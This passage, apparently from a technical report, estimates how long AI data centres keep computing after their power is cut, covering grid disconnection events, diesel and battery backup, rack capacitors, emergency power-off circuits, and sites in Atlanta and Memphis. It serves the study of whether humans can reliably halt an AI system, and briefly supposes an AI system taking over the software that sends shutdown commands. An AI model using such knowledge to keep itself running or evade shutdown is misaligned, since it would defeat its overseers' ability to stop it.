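80 MW × 5/60 hour ≈ 6.7 MWh.

The batteries can power the computers for five minutes, but they need to do so for only one minute if the generators start normally. The other four minutes allow for problems, such as some engines failing to start and the controls having to try again. If no generator started, the computers would stop after five minutes.

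The generators supply the whole site, including the cooling. Over 48 hours they produce

100 MW × 48 hours = 4,800 MWh,

or 720 times as much energy as the full batteries hold. A large diesel generator burns about 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so this takes

4,800,000 kWh × 0.27 litres ≈ 1.3 million litres of diesel.

| Source | Load it feeds | Time | Energy supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries, until the generators take over | 80 MW | 1 minute | 1.3 MWh |
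| Batteries, in reserve | 80 MW | 4 more minutes | 5.3 MWh |
| Generators, on stored fuel | 100 MW | 48 hours | 4,800 MWh |

A road tanker carries roughly 30,000 litres, so filling the site's tanks from empty would take 43 tankers. At full load the site burns 27,000 litres an hour, so once its tanks ran dry it would need a tanker about every 67 minutes to keep running. One site could probably arrange this, but a whole region of data centres would struggle because they would all be competing for the same trucks. The 1,260 MW that stayed off the grid in 2024 would have needed about 340,000 litres for every hour on diesel.

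How long the site can run without the grid depends much more on its fuel than on its batteries. Doubling the fuel would add two days, while doubling the battery capacity would add five minutes if the generators failed and nothing if they worked.

### What a sudden loss of load does to the grid

Power plants have to match their output to customers' demand from second to second. When a large amount of demand disappears, the plants briefly produce too much electricity, and the surplus energy makes their generators spin faster. This raises the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 hertz in the United States.

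In July 2024 the grid's frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. In July 2026, after a loss of demand about two and a half times as large, it reached 60.092 hertz. PJM had almost 4,000 MW too much generation, and much of the surplus flowed to neighbouring grids, raising PJM's net exports from about 2,100 to 5,300 MW in 30 seconds. Operators told power plants to reduce their output and had the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC's standard allows.

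Voltage also rises. Heavily loaded lines lose voltage along their length, so utilities connect capacitor banks to raise it again. If the load vanishes, the capacitors push the voltage too high. In 2024 it reached 107% of normal before operators disconnected some of the capacitors. High voltage can drive more data centres off the grid, and each departure raises the voltage further, as the second wave of departures in 2026 showed. The process stopped after two waves that morning.

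None of the three events caused a blackout. Mike Bryson, PJM's senior vice president of operations, told Blunt and Hiller that the first two had caused concern but no emergency, and wondered what would happen if PJM lost 3,000 or 5,000 MW. Less than five months after their article appeared, it lost about 3,800 MW. Smaller grids can withstand less. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has estimated that suddenly losing more than about 2,600 MW would put its system at risk of failure.

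Data centres elsewhere have also cut their demand abruptly. Brandon Owens, founder of the energy data platform AIxEnergy, lists four such events in Ireland, including cuts of 74 MW in January 2022 and 387 MW in May 2025. The American Public Power Association, covering NERC's annual review, reported two drops in demand of more than 1,000 MW at US data centres during 2025, and many of more than 100 MW.

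*Large Load Disturbance Events*, from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid engineers, compares the problem to the North American blackout of 2003. Power plants then had protection settings that made sense for each plant but together disconnected so many at once that the failure spread. Data centres now pose the same problem, except that they disconnect demand instead of supply. An owner loses almost nothing by switching to battery but a great deal if a rack goes down, so every owner chooses cautious settings. Savalia adds that companies copy the same design from one campus to the next, which makes their sites more likely to disconnect at the same time.

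### New rules for staying connected

Grid operators want data centres to "ride through" a brief fault, meaning to stay connected or reconnect as soon as the voltage recovers. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the July 2026 fault that the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid", because the line's protection had worked correctly. Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026) reports that PJM is considering ride-through rules of its own.

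NERC's standards have not applied to data centres so far. NERC issued a first alert in September 2025, describing repeated losses of more than 1,000 MW, and a stronger one on 4 May 2026, only the third at that level in its history. The draft in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) lists seven "essential actions" for the companies that plan and run the grid, including collecting data on how each site transfers to backup, studying how much load a region could safely lose, installing fault recorders, and setting up direct communication with the data centres. The companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty if they don't take the actions.

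On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. In October, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the proposed standards had passed their final ballot. They would cover computing sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

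This first set covers connection requirements and the data planners need. It sets no minimum for riding through a fault, but NERC expects to add one in 2027. In Texas, ERCOT's ride-through rules took effect on 1 August 2026. Henry writes in *Large Load Risk* that a draft NERC white paper recommends these rules as the starting point for the whole country.

A data centre that rides through a fault may use its backup power less, but it still has just as much of it. Under the Irish grid operators' proposal, for example, a data centre could still switch to its batteries during a voltage dip, as long as it returned to drawing at least 90% of its earlier demand from the grid within half a second of the voltage recovering. Its generators would remain ready for a longer failure. Such rules would make events like those in Virginia rarer, but they wouldn't make a data centre easier to stop.

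The data and the communication links could help more, because an official who wanted a site stopped would know whom to call and might know how long its backup would last. Owens also wants sites to tell the grid operator whether they have switched to backup power, which utilities generally can't see today.

### If someone had cut the grid on purpose

If Dominion had deliberately opened the breakers to the same data centres to stop the computers, the first few minutes would have gone much as they did on 22 July, because the equipment responds to a loss of voltage whatever the cause. Batteries would have powered the servers, generators would have started, and Dominion would have seen demand fall by thousands of megawatts while most of the computing continued.

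After that, the real events differ from a deliberate cut, because the grid was available again almost at once and staff could return to it whenever they chose. In a deliberate cut, they would have had to stay on diesel for longer than the sites did in any of the three events. Over two days, some generators would probably break down. A site with enough spare generators could keep running, but others might have to shut down part of their load.

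To cut off 1,500 MW of data centres, the utility might also have had to open breakers for some 60 connections at 25 to 30 substations, going by Bauer's count for 2024. Opening them all at once would cause the same jump in frequency and voltage as the accidents did. An operator with time to prepare could reduce generation first and disconnect the sites in stages. This would be safer for everyone else on the grid, but it would add minutes or more to the halt time.

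Dominion found that one data centre had fed current back into the faulted line three times during the July 2026 event, though its preliminary findings don't explain how. The utility therefore could not assume that a line was dead because it had opened its own breakers, and a crew would need to check before working on it.

If the 100 MW site lost only its grid connection, its computers would keep running for about 48 hours on stored fuel, provided the tanks were full and enough generators worked. The authorities could block fuel deliveries, and the site would then stop when its tanks were empty. If deliveries continued, it might not stop at all.

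## Batteries and capacitors inside the AI rack

The capacitors inside a rack run out a few hundredths of a second after the power is cut, but a rack with its own batteries can keep computing for minutes.

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack combines 72 GPUs so that they work as one large processor. Supermicro, which builds these racks, gives an operating power of 132 to 140 kW in its data sheet *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026). The rack has eight power shelves, or trays of power supply units, in two groups of four so that it can keep running if it loses one group. The Open Compute Project, through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, publishes specifications for similar equipment. In its Open Rack V3 design, the power shelves and battery shelves plug into the same busbar, an upright conductor at the back of the rack.

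### Hold-up time

A power supply unit converts electricity in two stages, with capacitors between them. The first stage charges the capacitors from the alternating-current supply. The second draws on them to deliver a steady voltage of about 50 volts to the busbar. If the supply fails, the second stage keeps drawing on the capacitors, without needing a trigger, until their charge is too low to use.

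Keyhani, Shapiro and colleagues (2022), in *Open Rack V3 48V PSU Specification*, require each 3 kW unit to have 60 joules available for this. A joule is one watt for one second, so at full load the hold-up time is

60 J ÷ 3,000 W = 0.02 seconds, or 20 milliseconds.

The power supply units can carry 150% of their rated load in short bursts, but at that level the time they can keep supplying power after their input is cut falls to about 13 milliseconds. Advanced Energy's *Open Rack V3 5.5 kW 50 V HPR PSU* (2026), the data sheet for a larger unit meant for racks of around 100 kW, also gives a time of at least 20 milliseconds at full load. A rack drawing 140 kW uses 2,800 joules in 20 milliseconds.

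A real rack may last somewhat longer because it has spare power supplies. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* describes the previous model, which has 48 power supplies of 5.5 kW each. Together they could deliver 264 kW, but the rack draws at most 135 kW. If all the power supplies share the load and each has the same hold-up energy as Advanced Energy's, the rack would last nearly 40 milliseconds.

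Hold-up time lets the servers ride out very short interruptions. It also gives a rack battery, where there is one, time to take over.

### Capacitors that smooth the load

The GB300 has more capacitors than hold-up alone would require, because they also smooth the power swings that training causes and that the grid handles poorly. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, capacitors now fill about half the volume of each power supply. They charge when the GPUs use little power and discharge when they use a lot. When NVIDIA tested the new supplies on a GB200 rack training a language model, the peak power drawn from the grid fell by 30%.

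NVIDIA puts the storage at 65 joules per GPU. For the whole rack, that is

65 J × 72 = 4,680 J.

Divided by the rack's power, this gives

4,680 J ÷ 140,000 W ≈ 33 milliseconds,

or 35 milliseconds at 132 kW. The energy is less than a tenth of what a phone battery holds. It goes further in its normal job, because the capacitors then supply only the difference between a peak and the average. If the GPUs briefly needed 40 kW more than the average, the capacitors could cover it for about 0.12 seconds.

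The 33-millisecond estimate is based on full capacitors and a design that can use all their energy. If the cut came at the end of a burst of work, the capacitors would already be partly empty. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether the 65 joules include the energy for hold-up. If that energy is additional to 20 milliseconds of hold-up, the rack could run for about 55 milliseconds, still far too short for anyone to notice.

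The capacitors are too small to help when a whole job starts or stops, so NVIDIA handles those changes with software. When a job starts, the software gradually raises a cap on the GPUs' power. If a job ends abruptly, the software makes the GPUs burn power without doing useful work, then lowers their draw at a rate the grid can follow. An operator who ended a training run by command might therefore see the rack keep drawing a lot of power after the work had stopped, which makes a power meter a poor way to check whether the command worked.

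### Rack batteries

Rack batteries store thousands of times more energy than the capacitors. Analog Devices' *Smart Battery Backup for Uninterrupted Energy Part 1* describes a battery module the chip maker designed to the Open Compute Project's specification. Each module delivers 3 kW for four minutes. A shelf holds six, so it can supply 15 kW with one module to spare.

Analog Devices explains that a data centre needs this time to detect the outage, save vital data and move the work to another data centre. If the operator has set up automatic failover, cutting the power to one building to stop an AI system could start the same work somewhere else.

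The four minutes are a minimum for an ageing battery. Each module has 66 lithium-ion cells of at least 1.5 ampere-hours. At 3.5 volts per cell, a new module holds about 350 watt-hours, while supplying 3 kW for four minutes takes only 200. It might therefore last closer to seven minutes, unless its controller ended the discharge earlier. But operators can also use the batteries to reduce their peak demand from the grid. Keyhani and colleagues provisionally set a reserve of 120 seconds for this, so a cut at a busy hour might come when the batteries were well below full charge.

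A 15 kW shelf could carry only about a tenth of a GB300's load. Delta's *Battery Backup System* describes a shelf for AI racks that, after six years of use, can still deliver 33 kW for 90 seconds or 24 kW for 240 seconds. For the GB300, this gives two possible arrangements:

- Four shelves deliver 4 × 33 = 132 kW, enough for the low end of the rack's range, for 90 seconds.
- Six shelves deliver 6 × 24 = 144 kW, enough for the high end, for four minutes.

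The same shelf releases about 0.8 kWh when discharged at 33 kW and 1.6 kWh at 24 kW. A battery's voltage drops under a heavy load, so it reaches its lower limit while the battery still holds some energy. Dividing stored energy by power can therefore overestimate how long a battery will last near its maximum power.

| Energy store, for a rack drawing 140 kW | Energy | Time at full load |
|---|---|---|
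| Hold-up capacitors | 2,800 J | 20 milliseconds |
| Smoothing capacitors | 4,680 J | 33 milliseconds |
| Six battery shelves | 9.6 kWh, or about 35 million J | About 4 minutes |

Six stacked Delta shelves are 56 centimetres tall, a quarter of the rack's height. *800 VDC Architecture* (Huntington and Tu), NVIDIA's white paper on its next power systems, lists battery backup among the features that may not fit in the same rack as the computers. Many GB300 racks probably have no batteries of their own and rely on a central UPS. These racks would stop in well under a tenth of a second if the power were cut between them and the UPS.

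### Why opening a breaker starts the battery

A rack battery spends nearly all its time on standby, measuring the voltage on the busbar. According to Analog Devices, it begins to discharge once the voltage has been below 48.5 volts for two milliseconds, and must carry the full load within another two milliseconds. The power supplies are designed to trigger this discharge by lowering their output by 3 volts when they have used half their hold-up energy.

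| Time after the supply fails | What happens at full load |
|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | The power supplies start running on their capacitors, with the busbar at 50.5 volts |
| 10 milliseconds | Half the hold-up energy is gone, and the supplies lower the voltage to 47.5 volts |
| About 13 milliseconds | The voltage has been low for long enough, and the battery starts to discharge |
| About 15 milliseconds | The battery carries the whole load |
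| 20 milliseconds | The capacitors would have run out |

When the power supplies lose their input, the busbar voltage falls and the battery takes over. This happens whether a storm has brought down a power line, the utility has opened its breaker or someone has pressed an EPO button, because the fall in voltage does not indicate whether the cut was intentional.

Newer equipment uses a separate wire to signal the handover to the batteries. Advanced Energy's power supplies signal the batteries four to five milliseconds after losing their input, and the batteries start at once. The signal indicates only that the input has failed, so an EPO button that opens the breakers upstream of the rack triggers it just as a grid failure would.

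The US electrical code may already require the emergency power-off (EPO) button to cover batteries inside the rack. If the local authority counts a rack battery as an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a room that uses Article 645 needs an EPO circuit that reaches every battery shelf. Even a single 3 kW module has four times the power rating of the largest unit the article exempts.

### Turning the battery off

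After the supply is cut, a rack with its own battery keeps running until the battery is switched off or runs down. If a signal switches off the batteries before or as the breakers open, only the capacitors can still power the rack.

The Open Compute Project's specifications provide a way to send such a signal over a data cable. A controller called the rack monitor communicates with the power supplies and batteries, and Analog Devices notes that the batteries must let it control their charging and discharging. But Keyhani and Sun's *Open Rack V3 Modbus Communication Specification* (2021) allows the monitor to address only one device at a time and prohibits broadcasts. Six Delta shelves contain 36 battery modules, so under these rules the monitor would have to send 36 short commands, which would probably take about a second in total.

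Reliability is a bigger problem than speed. *Open Rack V3 Power Shelf* (Keyhani, Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) requires the power system to keep operating normally if its monitoring module fails. This helps owners avoid outages, but a broken or disconnected monitor leaves the rack running with no way to stop it by command. The same happens if an attacker or an AI system takes over the software that sends the commands.

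Advanced Energy's power supplies have an emergency-off command that comes closer to an emergency power-off (EPO). A unit that receives the command changes the voltage on a wire shared with the others, and they all switch off together and stay off. The 2022 specification already had a pin for this wire but listed it as having "no use case currently". The data sheet describes the command's effect on the power supplies but not on the batteries. Any battery that responds to the busbar voltage would start to discharge as soon as the supplies switched off.

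If there is a short circuit on the busbar, the power supplies already switch off without sending the signal that starts the batteries, presumably because the batteries would feed the fault. Designers could treat an emergency-off command the same way, as long as the batteries also ignored the falling voltage. However, the lock-out clears when the input power goes off and comes back on, so anyone who opened and reclosed the breaker could restart the rack.

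A dedicated wire to the batteries would avoid the software altogether. Vertiv's *12VDC Power System*, the manual for an older Open Compute rack system with power supplies and batteries in the same shelf, shows a similar connection, a terminal labelled "EPO Signal". The current power supplies have a short connector pin that could serve the same purpose. When a technician pulls a unit out, this pin disconnects first and turns off the output before the main contacts separate, which prevents an electric arc. Analog Devices mentions the same signal on the battery modules. A designer could run this circuit through an emergency switch, and a broken wire would then turn the modules off instead of disabling the switch.

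Without any of these, a person could pull the battery modules out by hand. On a GB300 rack with six Delta shelves, removing about 15 of the 36 modules would probably be enough, because the rest could no longer carry the load. At five seconds each, this would take a little over a minute. But the 80 MW of computers in the earlier examples would fill about 570 such racks, so unless the site had a very large staff, the batteries would run out before people could get to every rack.

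Waiting is the simplest method and works as long as the supply stays off. After 45 seconds without input, the power supplies send a warning called a "power loss siren", which could prompt the cluster's software to save its work. If someone restores the supply even briefly, the power supplies restart by themselves, usually within about eight seconds. The batteries take much longer to recover. Delta's shelf charges at 1.65 kW, so it needs about an hour to recharge fully from empty, and a second cut during that hour would stop the rack sooner.

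### Batteries beside the rack at 800 volts

As the electronics manufacturer Flex points out, removing the 48-volt busbar also removes the natural place to connect rack batteries, so the first 800-volt designs put them in a cabinet beside the computers. NVIDIA's version, the power rack, takes in alternating current and can supply about 660 kW. Huntington and Tu say production starts in the third quarter of 2026. In *Vendors gearing up for 800V DC adoption*, Bizo (2026) counted at least eight manufacturers showing similar designs at NVIDIA's conference in March, with installation planned as early as the first half of 2027.

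These cabinets have larger capacitors but smaller batteries, relative to the load. Each 18.3 kW power supply in NVIDIA's power rack stores 1,200 joules to smooth the load, which at full power would last

1,200 J ÷ 18,300 W ≈ 66 milliseconds.

The batteries are optional. A set of four delivers 80 kW for 60 seconds, so a Vera Rubin rack drawing 190 to 230 kW would need three sets. Together, the three sets hold 4 kWh, enough to run the rack for 63 to 76 seconds.

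Bizo, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, likewise expects batteries in power racks to last tens of seconds at full load, compared with several minutes for a typical central UPS. That still gives the generators time to start. Software that slows the computers down when the grid fails could make the batteries last a couple of minutes. Someone trying to stop an AI system would then have to wait longer, though the system would do less work per second.

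An operator would then cut the power at the cable between the two cabinets. NVIDIA's 800-volt cables already include a safety circuit that switches off the cable if anything comes loose, so that nobody can pull out a live connector. An emergency switch in that circuit could stop the rack, although Huntington and Tu describe the circuit only as protection for people handling the cables. Each cable carries up to 125 amperes, or 100 kW, so a Vera Rubin rack needs at least two or three.

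Later versions move the conversion to direct current further from the computers. NVIDIA expects cabinets at the end of a row to supply up to 2 MW through overhead conductors from the third quarter of 2027. A feeder breaker rated at 1,250 amperes could disconnect about 1 MW, or four to five Vera Rubin racks. Direct current is harder to interrupt than alternating current, which falls to zero many times a second, helping to put out the arc between a breaker's contacts. Even so, ordinary breakers sized for a single rack clear a fault within about 20 milliseconds, and electronic ones do so in less than one.

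Batteries can also be further from the computers. NVIDIA recommends large ones at the grid connection to keep a site running while its generators start. An EPO button in the computer room would cut off these batteries and everything else upstream. But designs for whole data halls also allow batteries on the 800-volt side, and Bizo expects Schneider Electric and Vertiv to offer central 800-volt UPS systems by around 2028. Huntington and Tu want the equipment that converts the power to have a shunt trip for fast shutdown. If that trip switched off only the converter, a battery connected after it could take over, as a rack battery does today, but for an entire row or hall. To prevent this, the same signal would also have to open the battery's breaker.

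According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production*, an Open Compute Project specification published in July 2026 requires insulation monitoring, arc detection and connectors that cannot be unplugged under load. These protect against shock and fire. Huntington and Tu expect alternating and direct current to coexist for the foreseeable future, so one hall could contain racks with no batteries, with batteries inside and with batteries alongside. An EPO circuit that opened only the alternating-current breakers would stop the racks without batteries almost at once, but the others would keep running for a minute or more.

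## Atlanta and Memphis: an AI site with no backup and one with its own power supply

Microsoft's AI campus near Atlanta has no UPS units and no standby generators for its chips. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, runs its Colossus 2 campus on a gas-fired power plant, hundreds of container-sized batteries and, since late November 2026, a large grid connection. If both sites lost grid power, the chips in Atlanta would probably stop in about a tenth of a second, while most or all of those in Memphis could keep running.

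### An AI campus without backup

Rojas (2026), in *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips*, describes a building with no diesel generators, fuel tanks or battery room. The building is part of Microsoft's Fairwater campus, which opened in October 2025 in Fayetteville, just south of Atlanta. Microsoft confirms the main point in *Infinite scale* (2025), writing that it chose the site for its reliable grid supply and can therefore do without on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution for "the GPU fleet". Dual-corded distribution runs two separate feeds to each rack, so that the rack keeps power if one fails.

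Microsoft hasn't published the site's size. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images of their cooling equipment. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates 636 MW for the computers alone, in four buildings, the last two of which started up in June 2026. At Microsoft's figure of about 140 kW per rack, that is roughly 4,500 racks. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a whole site typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computers, which would bring the total to about 830 MW.

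### Why a training run can do without backup

After an outage, the operator of a training run restarts it from its last checkpoint and loses the work done since then, plus the time the restart takes. Nobody is waiting for a particular step of the run, as people wait for a payment to go through at a bank. If the power fails halfway through a transfer, the bank has to work out which account holds the money, and its customers can't pay for anything until the system is back.

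Suppose the software saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and a restart takes two hours. An outage then destroys 15 minutes of work on average, so with the restart, 2¼ hours are lost on top of the outage itself. Four short outages a year would lose nine hours, or 0.1% of the year.

Microsoft says the Atlanta site can achieve "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means that the power is on 99.99% of the time, and three nines means 99.9%. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the permitted downtime is

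8,760 × 0.01% ≈ 0.9 hours, or 53 minutes, for four nines, and

8,760 × 0.1% ≈ 8.8 hours for three nines.

So Microsoft expects the site to be without power for less than an hour a year, for the price of a supply that might be off for nearly nine hours. This describes what the site is capable of, not how it has performed, and Microsoft doesn't give the saving in dollars.

A rough calculation suggests that going without backup saves money. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the site at $24.1 billion, or about $550,000 an hour over five years. If backup for 636 MW of computers cost $1 million per megawatt (an illustrative round number) and lasted 15 years, it would cost about $42 million a year, equal to the capital cost of running the site for 77 hours. At 2¼ hours per outage, backup would pay for itself only if it prevented about 34 outages a year.

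However, availability measures total downtime, and even a very short interruption can stop a training run. The six voltage dips in Virginia in July 2024 lasted a third of a second in total, which would hardly change a yearly availability figure. But each lasted at least twice as long as a typical power supply unit's 20-millisecond hold-up time. Even one of them might have stopped every chip at a site like Atlanta's and forced the owner to restart the run.

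Backup power matters more when a model is answering users, who notice at once if it stops. Microsoft designed the Fairwater sites for several kinds of work besides the largest training runs. An operator with many data centres can send users' requests to another one, so it may not need each building to keep running through a power failure.

### What a grid cut would do in Atlanta

If the utility opened its breakers, they would take about 50 milliseconds to interrupt the current. The capacitors in the racks would then run the chips for another 20 to 55 milliseconds, based on the previous section's figures for similar equipment. The chips would therefore lose power in about a tenth of a second, which is less time than a person needs to react.

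The main doubt is whether batteries could keep any chips running after a power cut. Rojas writes that there is no battery room, but Microsoft mentions an on-site energy storage system that smooths swings in the chips' power use. Microsoft hasn't said how much energy the system holds or where it connects. Many batteries of this kind copy the grid's alternating voltage and shut down when that voltage disappears. A more complex design can produce the voltage itself and might power some of the chips for a while.

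A very reliable supply usually has several lines into the substation, in case one fails, and the utility would have to disconnect all of them to cut the power. Shutting down racks from inside the building is easier because, without dual-corded distribution, each rack has only one feed, and disconnecting it stops the rack. Microsoft puts the power of a full row, about ten racks, at 1,360 kW, so the whole site has around 470 rows.

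Microsoft's statement covers only the GPU fleet and doesn't list the equipment that still has backup power. Building rules generally require backup for fire alarms and emergency lighting. Microsoft also has good reason to provide it for storage servers, network switches and control systems, which use little power compared with the GPUs and can be awkward to restart. If these systems do have backup, a grid cut would stop the computation, but the saved model would remain on running servers connected to the network, and someone could still copy it to another site.

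The work could also continue elsewhere. Microsoft has linked Atlanta by optical fibre to its first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, and to older AI supercomputers, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites working on a single job. A job that spanned both campuses could restart in Wisconsin after Atlanta lost power. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* lists resilience among the benefits of moving work between the sites.

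### The power plant across the state line

Colossus 2 is larger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the computers' power at 946 MW in August 2026, rising to 1,531 MW in early 2027, when a third building is due to be finished. Multiplying by 1.3 gives about 1,230 MW for the whole site now and 1,990 MW next year. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use the chips.

The campus is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its gas turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of an old Duke Energy power station. Each turbine is a jet-like engine that turns a generator. According to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, xAI faced opposition in Memphis and bought the Southaven site in mid-2025. Mississippi's regulators then let it run turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit. Medium-voltage lines carry the power across the state border to the data halls.

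Counts of the turbines vary by source and date. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, includes a count from satellite images and earlier figures from a lawsuit. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) repeats the latest count, which *Scientific American* attributed to Mississippi's regulators.

| When, in 2026 | Temporary turbines | Who counted |
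|---|---|---|
| April | 33 | Groups suing xAI over air pollution |
| Soon afterwards | 46 | Mississippi's environmental regulator |
| Mid-May | 59, with about 1.3 gigawatts (GW) of capacity | Cleanview |
| July | 69 | Mississippi's regulators |

The rise is consistent with a site that was still adding machines, although the first figure was an undercount. Cleanview describes the 59 machines it counted as a mix of trailer-mounted and semi-permanent units. Some of the temporary turbines could stay until July 2027. Mississippi has also issued a permit for another 41 turbines, which are permanent. Cleanview lists 17 of 16.5 MW, 16 of 35 MW and 8 of 50 MW, or about 1,240 MW (1.24 GW) in total, and none of them had been installed by May. The state has since upheld the permit against an appeal, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

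Colossus 2 ran without the grid until November. In May, Cleanview found that it had no utility power at all, so nobody could have stopped it then by opening a utility breaker. This is stronger evidence than the Virginia events, which require inferring from the utility's meters that the computers kept running.

### The new grid connection

On 29 November 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was being connected at 500 kilovolts to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, and that the link would provide almost a gigawatt. The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported the next day that Colossus 2 and the TVA grid were officially linked. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) quotes a TVA post that welcomed SpaceX and mentioned large-scale battery storage at the site.

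TVA has confirmed the connection but not the one-gigawatt figure. According to Voltgrid News, the only approval on record, from the TVA board's meeting on 20 August, is for a load of "more than 100 megawatts". It also reports that the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), supplied less than 160 MW to SpaceXAI's two Memphis campuses combined. If any of that power reaches Colossus 2, both TVA and MLGW would have to disconnect the site to cut off its grid supply.

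Turbines can remain in place after a site connects to the grid. xAI had as many as 35 at the older Colossus 1 and removed most of them as grid power arrived, but Cleanview still counted 12 in May, with about 198 MW of capacity. The company has been buying more for its newer sites. SpaceX agreed in April to pay about $2 billion for mobile turbines, and Musk has confirmed an order for five much larger ones totalling 1,900 MW.

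### How long the batteries would last

A Megapack is a Tesla battery about the size of a shipping container. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* bases the figure of 720 Megapacks at Colossus 2 on a satellite image from 11 July 2026. Neither Tesla nor SpaceXAI has confirmed it. Novaknown, which relays the details, gives an estimated capacity of 2.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 2,800 MWh, which is about 3.9 MWh per Megapack.

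Other figures are higher. Riley Trettel, a developer at SpaceXAI, gave TVA's board a figure of 3.3 GWh in August. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that the company was already installing 5.9 GWh by early November, or about 1,500 Megapacks of the same size. These figures may all be right, but for different dates or stages of the project.

With the 720 Megapacks fully charged and nothing else supplying the site, the running time is

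2,800 MWh ÷ 1,230 MW ≈ 2.3 hours, or about 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Battery capacity | Running time at today's load (1,230 MW) | At the load expected in early 2027 (1,990 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 GWh, from the July count | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| 3.3 GWh, from Trettel | 2 hours 41 minutes | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| 5.9 GWh, from Knuhtsen and colleagues | 4 hours 48 minutes | 2 hours 58 minutes |

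These times are calculated entirely from estimates. The battery capacities come either from a count of the batteries and an assumed model, or from a company's statement. The load comes from Epoch AI's interpretation of the cooling equipment and a typical ratio of a site's total power use to that of its computers. The batteries may also be half empty when the power is cut, which would halve the time.

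The batteries are also limited in how much power they can supply at once. Novaknown reports that 720 Megapacks can supply between 720 MW and 1.4 GW, depending on the model. The highest output could power the whole site, but the lowest could power less than 60% of it. In that case, the batteries would disconnect to prevent damage unless the site's controls shut down some of the halls within moments. If they did, the remaining halls could run for nearly four hours.

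Doug McGowan, who heads MLGW, has mentioned 2,000 MW "behind the meter". That is a figure for power, so it doesn't contradict any of the capacities in the table. It may combine the 1,300 MW of turbines with the 720 MW of batteries, which total 2,020 MW, but MLGW hasn't explained the number.

Batteries of this size also absorb swings in the chips' power use, which would otherwise strain the turbines, and backup during outages may not be their main purpose. At Colossus 1, however, Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* describes 150 MW of Megapacks as backup for outages and times of high demand.

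### A customer that leaves the grid on request

When the grid is short of power, TVA can ask Colossus 2 to stop drawing from it for up to four hours, a practice utilities call curtailment. This is according to Novaknown, which cites Canary Media; the contract is not public. The arrangement gives TVA a very large customer whose demand it can curtail on hot afternoons, and it gives SpaceXAI a connection that TVA might otherwise have delayed or refused.

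TVA can order the site off the grid, but this does not work as an off switch, because the batteries and turbines are meant to keep the chips computing during the disconnection. The arrangement requires SpaceXAI to have equipment that makes a grid disconnection harmless, and every curtailment would give the company practice at running the site without the grid.

The batteries need not do this alone. To replace a full gigawatt from TVA for four hours, they would have to supply

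1,000 MW × 4 hours = 4,000 MWh,

which is more than the 2,800 MWh in the July estimate but well within 5.9 GWh. With the smaller battery, the turbines would have to cover at least 300 MW of the gap. If the grid supplies much less than Musk says, even the smaller battery would be enough.

On 20 August, Trettel told TVA's board that the battery was "not yet connected to TVA's grid". The November connection may have changed that, but neither company has reported a curtailment since, so nobody outside the companies has seen the arrangement work.

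### What someone would have to cut in Memphis

Someone trying to stop Colossus 2 from outside would have to deal with its grid connection, turbines and batteries. The table is based on today's load of 1,230 MW and on the assumptions that the grid can supply 1 GW, the turbines can supply 1.3 GW, and the batteries hold 2.8 GWh and can deliver 1.4 GW.

| What someone cuts | What still supplies the halls | Likely result |
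|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Turbines and batteries | Full load, with no fixed limit |
| Turbines | Grid and batteries | Full load for about 12 hours, then about 80% of it |
| Grid connection and turbines | Batteries | Full load for about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Grid connection and batteries | Turbines | Full load, if the turbines can follow the swings in demand |
| All three | Any backup inside the halls | Milliseconds without backup, minutes or longer with it |

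In the second row, the grid falls 230 MW short of the load, and 2,800 MWh divided by 230 MW is about 12 hours.

The batteries matter in the fourth row even though the turbines alone have enough capacity. In an earlier example, the power draw of 50,000 GPUs alternates between 35 and 7 MW. At the same rate per GPU, a single job on Colossus 2's roughly 550,000 GPUs could swing by about 300 MW within seconds. Turbines can't change their output that fast, so without the grid or batteries to absorb the swings, their protection systems might shut them down. Cutting the grid and batteries but not the turbines could therefore still stop the site, but not reliably.

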